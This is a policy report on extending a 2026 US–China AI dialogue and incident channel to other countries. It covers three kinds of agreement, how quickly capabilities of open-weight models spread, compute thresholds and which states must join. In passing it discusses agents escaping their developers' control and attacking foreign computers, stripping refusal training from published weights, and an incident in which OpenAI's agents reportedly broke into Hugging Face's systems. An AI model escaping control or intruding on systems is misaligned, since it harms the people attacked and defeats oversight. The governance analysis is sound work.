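# Extending a US–China AI agreement to other countries: the G7's role and the problem of non-state actors

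## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 their governments set up a dialogue on the technology and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This agreement is bilateral, meaning that it holds between two states. Extending it would make it multilateral, with many states taking part and membership usually open to more. Other countries could join by accession, the formal act of joining an agreement that other states have already made. They could also work through looser bodies such as the G7, a forum of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, in which the EU also takes part. The G7 has no treaty and no legal powers. A country that has not joined an agreement is a non-party state. Much of the worry behind the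 diplomacy concerns criminals and terrorists, who are called non-state actors because they act for no government.

No one has yet extended a US–China AI agreement to other countries, and so far there is little to extend. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk, to set up the incident channel and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Nothing in the record limits AI development or provides for verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, whether it is keeping the rules it agreed to.

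A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Developers look for dangerous capabilities through evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or restrict who may use it. They are hard to maintain on an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, because anyone can run and alter it and nobody can recall it.

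### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China have not put any of the commitments described below into a joint text. Either each government published its own text, or the only record is an official's account of what the leaders told each other.

Formal US–China talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. They covered military uses of AI, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The talks produced no known commitment.

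Six months later, on 16 November, Biden met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Lima. The White House announced that the two had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step.

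The Lima statement may not have committed either government to much. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, for its own or perhaps similar reasons, and they negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. On that reading, the statement required neither side to give anything up, which would help explain why they could make it while formal nuclear arms talks were stalled.

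### The protocol of May 2026

The subject came up again when President Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing for a summit in May 2026. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic had used to find previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not release Mythos to the public. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use such a model against banks and markets.

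On 14 May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a "protocol", in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In the same interview, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. He added that the United States would build its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world". Bessent was therefore considering other countries from the beginning, but as recipients of American practice rather than as parties to any agreement.

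China's confirmation was narrower. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. His remarks, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mention neither a protocol nor non-state actors. Both governments therefore confirmed the dialogue, but Bessent's account is the only source for the protocol, which is the part that concerns criminals and terrorists.

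### The dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026

The dialogue developed within trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who met with their teams in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. On the first day, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI". China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during this round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

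Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on 26 September. The two lists' passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, match almost clause for clause.

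| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Standing | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
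| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The similar wording suggests that negotiators agreed on the sentences together and that each government then published them in its own vocabulary. They remain two separate national texts. Their dates differ slightly, and China's commerce ministry soon gave a third, "before the end of November", in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

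The difference in names drew more attention than it deserves, since it does not affect the scope of the dialogue or the channel. "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's official name for artificial intelligence since September 2026, and it does not imply AI beyond human ability. The White House claimed that both countries had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese texts kept using "AI".

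The channel's purpose matters much more, and neither text specifies it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The wording also changed by the time of the summit, from Bessent's proposed "notification mechanism" to a "communication channel". The first term suggests a duty to notify, whereas the second leaves each government free to decide whether to use the channel.

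Bessent said future sessions could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Neither country's text includes these topics. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI worldwide and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing it. That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's idea in May of extending American practice to all other countries. The two governments had agreed on little, but they had already begun to differ over how to extend an agreement to other countries.

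Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that, in addition to the eight outcomes China listed from the visit, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The summary of that item does not mention AI.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account so far of what the dialogue is supposed to do. He said the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he expected them to alert each other to serious incidents involving those models. He made no commitment to slow development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the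 same event and argued for cooperation in general terms. The exchange of testing practices goes beyond anything in the September texts, and Bessent's statement is the only evidence for it. His expectation that the governments will alert each other is also weaker than a promise by either side to do so.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and he counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's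 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Xi could have meant military decisions, but the quoted words do not mention them.

The Shenzhen understanding covers military decisions in general, a much broader scope than the Lima statement's focus on nuclear weapons, but the record of it is weaker. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

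Trump gave mixed signals about going further. *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times, quotes him speaking of "joint guardrails" and saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but in those remarks he named no rule that would follow. VOA reported that he also declared at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to turn a bilateral understanding into a multilateral one. Competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

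Whether the November session of the dialogue took place is unconfirmed. The Straits Times, VOA and Rediff do not mention one in their reports on Shenzhen. The session is hard to confirm partly because observers disagreed about what it was to be. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the "next exchange" in the White House text to mean the meeting of the two presidents, while China's commerce ministry described a further round of the dialogue that Bessent and He had begun in September. If the newspaper was right, the exchange did take place and its known result is the spoken understanding on military decisions, but if the ministry was right, no result is known so far.

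### Three kinds of agreement

An AI agreement can commit the countries that join it to very different things. This report distinguishes three kinds of commitment and refers to them by letter.

Under an agreement of kind A, a government that learns of an AI incident that could harm another party warns that party promptly. The incident might be an agent that has escaped its developer's control and is attacking foreign computers, or the theft of a model with dangerous capabilities. For this to work, the parties have to agree on which incidents count, who contacts whom, how fast and in how much detail. Nobody has to change how they build or release models. The main concern is that a government will fail to report an incident, because the other party would detect this breach only if it learned of the incident by other means.

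Kind B consists of common safeguards and release rules for models. Each party requires developers on its territory to run agreed evaluations before release and maintain agreed safeguards, and it blocks or restricts the release of models whose dangerous capabilities exceed an agreed level. Open-weight models are the hardest to cover because developers cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already have. A serious rule of kind B would have to restrict some open-weight releases, which would conflict with both governments' present policies. Chinese models are almost all open-source, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models for their "geostrategic value". Outsiders can easily see a forbidden public release, but a skipped or falsified evaluation is much harder to detect.

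An agreement of kind C limits training. The parties might set a ceiling on training compute, forbid certain methods or suspend the training of models above some size. These limits apply before there is a model to test, so the parties must verify compliance by checking chips, data centres and what runs in them. The incentive to cheat is also strongest under this kind of agreement, because a party that trained in secret could gain a lead over those that complied.

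The September channel is an outline of a kind A agreement that still lacks definitions. Bessent's May protocol would belong to kind B if the two governments wrote it down as a set of duties, and the exchange of testing practices he described in November is preparation for such an agreement. Nothing in the record comes close to kind C. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up, and China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls in September as fearmongering. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings belong to none of the three kinds. They concern what armed forces let AI decide and don't limit which models exist or who can obtain them, so they would do nothing about a criminal group with a capable model.

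Two governments can benefit somewhat from running an incident channel by themselves. Rules of kinds B and C lose their effect once developers elsewhere can build or copy equally capable models, so most of the interest in extension to other countries concerns the kinds of agreement that Washington and Beijing have not made.

### How much to expect from the dialogue

American analysts disagreed about the dialogue's purpose before it had a name. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to seek agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development in exchange for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". That points to strong rules of kind B, or even kind C. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could build a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military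 escalation, the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. He does not expect arms control. His proposal combines kind A with the beginnings of kind B.

MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote both men, wrote in July 2026 that each expects too much. They want a standing exchange between technical experts in the two governments about a short list of risks: offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to describe this approach: each country adopts a measure because it thinks the measure sensible, not in return for a concession. Red lines and release restrictions might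 come later, once the exchange had restored a minimum of trust. They cite the Lima statement as an example of what such talks can yield.

They would also exclude several subjects from the dialogue, including US export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-source models. McGuire, who favours tighter export controls, agrees that the dialogue should not cover them. So does Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who told the news agency AFP, as TAG24 reported, that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere.

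Events since July fit the modest forecast better than the ambitious ones. There is an incident channel, which looks like Triolo's mechanism without the red lines, but no sign of the constraints that McGuire wants. The format also differs from the one the Brookings paper asked for. The paper blamed the failure in Geneva on mismatched delegations and on talk that strayed into trade, but the two governments have since put the dialogue under the trade negotiations, led by the officials who run them. Those officials, Bessent and He, have the authority to strike deals, but it is not publicly known whether the people who test models take part in the talks.

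More basically, parallel action produces only what each government would have been willing to do alone. Both would readily keep nuclear weapons under human control, but they probably would not both forbid publishing the parameters of dangerous models, since MacCarthy and Schonander themselves expect Beijing to see pressure on open-source models as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Yet the purpose Bessent announced in May was to keep the strongest models from non-state actors, and it is hard to see how the two countries could do that without some rule on release. McGuire is right that this would take bargaining, but neither government has shown any wish to bargain over its own models, and they have no agreed way to check that the other is complying.

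The same disagreement applies to extending an agreement to other countries. MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue could grow into a network of specialised officials from many governments, modelled on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024 without China. They insist that any such body stay "rigidly non-regulatory". They think China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation and the idea of a US-led coalition to shape AI rules, raised at the 2026 G7 meeting, should proceed separately, if at all. An extension on those terms would spread good testing practice to more countries while leaving each free to release what it liked.

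## How quickly dangerous capabilities spread beyond the leading developers

The longer a dangerous capability stays with the developers who first build it, the less it matters that other countries remain free to release what they like. If it stayed with them for ten years, the United States and China could settle the main questions between themselves and invite others later, but if it stayed for only six months, a two-country agreement would start to lose its effect soon after it began. Researchers have found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year, depending on the study.

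### Four routes outward

A capability can spread to others when a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), when someone steals them, when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, or when another developer independently trains a comparable model.

The first developer to reach a capability rarely releases its model's weights. More often, a rival reaches a similar level some months later and releases its own. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, notes that developers can then no longer monitor use or ban users, and that people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Hardware is a smaller obstacle to running these models than one might expect. *Open-weight models*, a running list of results from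 the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

A thief who copies the weights from a developer's computers avoids the cost of training and gets the model with its full capabilities, free of the developer's monitoring. A thief can also take models that the developer has withheld from the public, such as Claude Mythos. In principle, the lag between the developer having a capability and the thief getting it could be days. Researchers can't calculate an average lag for stolen models, as they do for published ones, because a careful thief keeps the theft secret.

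In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which takes fewer resources than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. The developer needs access to the stronger model, but not to its weights, and the new model can learn only what appears in those answers.

Independent training needs no access to anyone else's model. It becomes easier over time as chips improve and researchers find methods that use less computation. The first success also helps later developers, because it shows that the capability is achievable and often reveals part of how to achieve it.

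In practice these routes overlap. A company may train a model largely by its own methods, add material distilled from a competitor's model and publish the result. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much distillation went into a given model, so the lags below measure the combined effect of these routes.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The weights of a closed model are private, so people can use it only through its developer's service. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The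 four-month lag is the average gap between those two dates.

The four-month estimate depends on how Epoch defined "significantly". Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight months apart. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so open models were not catching up on this measure.

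Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Leading companies hold back some of their strongest models, so the index never includes them. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight. It also warns that private tests could overstate the gap, because people who test Chinese open models may rely on outside hosting companies that serve a degraded version.

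General ability is only a proxy for dangerous capability, so the AISI study, which tested cyberattack skills directly, is more useful here. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. In one set of tests, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work that a technically minded novice could manage to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

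The other set asked models to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks without human help. The main example is a corporate network with about 20 machines, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025.

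The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated corporate network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. V4-Pro must therefore be more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

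Later results do not show the gap between open and closed models continuing to close. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the leading open model on its cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's tests differ from AISI's, so the two figures cannot be treated as a trend, but they are similar.

All these lags measure how old a closed model was when an open model equalled it, which doesn't show how long open models will take to equal the newest closed model. A calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference. On an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, only 3.4 months after a closed model first reached that score, but the best closed model already scored 60. The two ways of counting agree if progress is steady, but not if the frontier has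 just jumped. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, and it warns that its 4-to-7-month lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

The first evidence on that point suggests a longer wait. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. One test measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, the leading US models averaged about 76% on this test,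 while Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense if the stronger models' developers restrict answers about exploits, since a model trained on those models' outputs could not learn from the withheld answers.

The study *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a different benchmark and found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while a capable open reasoning model came out four months after OpenAI's first. Some capabilities can therefore take much longer to spread than the average of a few months.

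A model that is half a year behind the leading ones may still be dangerous. Epoch reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with V4-Pro. For an attacker choosing weakly defended targets, price may matter more than the last few months of capability. However, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which made attacks easier to complete than they would be against an organisation watching for them.

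### How fast the compute requirement falls

How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depends on what a handful of companies decide to publish. A more basic measure is how much training compute a given capability needs and how fast that amount falls as methods improve. Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Using models from 2012 to 2023, it found that this compute halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent improvement has come from later stages, so threefold is likely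 to be low for current models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used the method behind Epoch's index to produce a newer figure. They model capability as

capability = k · ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from using more of it, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k they needed models that a company had trained in the same way at different sizes, and they had three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

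That sixfold figure is sensitive to the choice of models. The same calculation gives 4 with Llama 2 alone and 20 with Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The study also excludes distilled models, to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. This is sensible for studying the science of training, but it leaves out one of the main ways capabilities spread.

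*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. MIRI is a Californian organisation that argues for halting work towards superhuman AI. Frontier progress is how much improved methods help the leaders reach new capabilities. Catch-up progress is how fast the cost of reaching a capability falls for everyone else once someone has reached it. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know the capability is attainable and can learn from the leader's model.

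The MIRI researcher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score, he picked out every model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fitted a line through those records. The slopes varied widely between scores. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction per year in the compute needed, and an average using weights he chose was about 60-fold. His overall estimate, which also drew on earlier studies, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

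Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments to the full post. He suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had created the effect, since almost any successor would look efficient beside them. When the researcher excluded both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that claim. His other objections stand. Developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and some benchmark questions have leaked into training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. All three make training compute appear to have fallen faster than it did.

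By the end the two men's views were fairly close. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. Each forecast how small a training run could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score a year after that model's September 2025 release. The researcher's number implied a 20-fold reduction and Shah's about 13-fold, though Shah thought the benchmark would overstate the real change. Their forecasts are hard to check now because the index has been revised. DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 on the earlier version, while the best closed model in June 2026 scored only 60 on the revised one.

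Epoch AI's data on individual models show why estimates of the rate of catch-up are high. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. One pair is weak evidence, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but such pairs would be rare if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell only threefold a year.

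### What this does to a fixed compute threshold

These rates matter for any agreement that draws a line at an amount of training compute. Suppose that a capability needs C₀ operations today and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it needs C₀/gᵗ. Setting this equal to a lower amount, C₁, and solving for t gives

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(g)

Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table gives the time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, and until 10²² is.

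| Yearly reduction (g) | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The two lower amounts come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI paper that drafts a treaty of kind C, to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. If these thresholds stayed fixed, in one to four years a developer could build what needs 10²⁶ FLOP today while staying just under the ban. In two to eight years, the developer could do so without telling anyone, by staying below 10²² FLOP.

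To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the threshold by the same factor g every year. At 16-fold a year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 6 × 10²² within a year. Each reduction brings more companies and universities under the rule and makes a forbidden run easier to hide. Scher and colleagues accept that thresholds would need revision. They also propose restricting research into better training methods, which is meant to lower g. If restrictions cut g from 16 to 3, the time to 10²⁴ would rise from 1.7 years to 4.2. That is a large gain, but governments would have to enforce limits on research as well as on hardware.

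A compute threshold set too high misses dangerous models from the start. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered it, even though it matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short cyber tasks.

The figures in the table depend on several assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that g is constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced past gains to a few large changes. At the computing scales of 2023, 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If future gains follow the same pattern, the requirement will stay nearly flat for a while and then drop suddenly, and a threshold reviewed every few years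 could become outdated between reviews.

The same paper found that progress depends on the scale of training. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over a decade, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold for very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Methods that save a lot of compute at 10²⁶ FLOP may save less at 10²⁴ and less again at 10²². If so, lower thresholds would last longer than the formula and the right-hand column of the table suggest.

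The formula also counts operations, not money. Because chips get cheaper per operation, the price of reaching a capability falls faster than the compute required. The result also depends on whoever runs the smaller training run knowing the newest methods, which is a fair assumption while researchers publish freely but a poor one for an isolated group. I therefore read the result as one to four years for a competent developer who keeps up with the field.

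### Whether others will acquire the capabilities regardless

A limit can be meant to prevent an actor from ever getting a capability, or to delay the actor until other people have had time to prepare. Opponents of limits often argue that others will acquire the same capabilities anyway, so restraint only makes the leaders lose their lead. Whether this is right depends on which of the two purposes the limit serves.

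A compute ceiling cannot permanently keep a capability from competent developers unless research stops too. As long as methods improve, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Even if it falls only threefold a year, it will fall a hundredfold in just over four years.

It is much weaker against delay, because followers closed the gap in a few months while the leaders kept advancing, sold access to their models and published some of their methods. No one has measured how slowly followers would have moved otherwise. A reader of the MIRI post argued that if small models owe their efficiency to distillation from large ones, the outlook for governance is less bleak, since someone has to build the large one first. A 16-fold or 60-fold rate may therefore describe a world without an agreement better than a world with one.

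An agreement would have the most influence over the publication of models. Kyle Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, that American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the top models. A joint release rule could therefore cover most of them. It would have to apply before a model is released, and a single capable developer outside the rule could undo it. Current American policy does not attempt this. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

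Developers can slow distillation by controlling who may use their strongest models. For example, Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Such controls work only if every provider of a comparable model applies them, and they lose most of their effect once an open-weight model is good enough to distill from. Common security standards could make models harder to steal, though they would protect least against a government with a capable intelligence service.

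Independent training is the hardest route to close, but for now it is also the most demanding. Scher and colleagues note that frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. They put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 5,000 would cost more than $150 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Chan adds that the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the United States and China. Chip smuggling lowers this barrier but does not remove it.

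Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the same collection as Chan, is more pessimistic. He argues that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint of nuclear plants. He and Scher's team are describing different scales of computing. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a facility that is hard to hide, but a run of 10²² FLOP does not. As algorithms improve, capabilities that once needed the larger kind of run can be reached with the smaller kind.

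A state with money and engineers can train its own model, so compute limits and chip controls matter most for states. Hardly any criminal or terrorist group could do this, so these groups depend on what others publish, what they can steal, and closed models whose safeguards they can get around. A rule on releasing models would do more to restrain them than a limit on training, at least until training requires far less compute.

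AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools. That time still exists. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A few months can be enough to repair a piece of software, but they are of little use to a hospital that cannot update its machines, or against a biological threat that calls for new vaccines. Withholding weights can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

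Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is close to the measured lag of open models. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Both figures are rough judgements, and the second depends on how far behind the next developer is and whether the two countries also stop publishing the models and methods it would learn from.

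## Deciding which other countries have to take part

A country has to take part in an AI agreement if the agreement would fail without something that only its government can do. By this test, some agreements need only a few countries and others need very many, and a country's wealth or diplomatic weight is a poor guide to whether it is needed. For example, the Netherlands matters for a limit on training because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, but it matters no more for an incident channel than any other country whose computers could be attacked.

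A government may have less power over an industry within its borders than it appears to. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country's companies supply and which ones its territory hosts. Swiss companies supply nine elements and Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnamese companies supply one and Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither supplying nor hosting is enough on its own to give a government control. A data centre in Malaysia might belong to an American company, contain chips made in Taiwan and serve a Chinese customer. Malaysia can inspect the building, the United States can give orders to the owner and China can regulate the customer, so which of them has to sign depends on what the agreement is trying to control.

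### Incident warnings

An agreement of kind A needs information from whoever notices an incident first, usually a developer, the victim or the company whose computers the attacker used. Two governments can usefully exchange such warnings by themselves, so no third country has to take part. Chip makers have nothing special to contribute.

The most useful countries to add are those that host large data centres. Chan describes a group that attacks one country while making the attack appear to come from another, and wants a US–China channel through which the two governments could identify the real source before the crisis escalates. If the group rented its servers in a third country, the evidence would be there, and Washington and Beijing might not be able to get it in time. Countries with strong AI developers come next, because a model that escapes control or is stolen could have been developed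 there. Leaving out any one of these countries means that some warnings never arrive, but the rest of the channel still works.

### Release rules and the next open model

Kind B depends on developers, so the parties need the government of every country where a company could train a model above the agreed level and publish it to take part. Countries that host data centres matter less, because people can run many published models on modest hardware.

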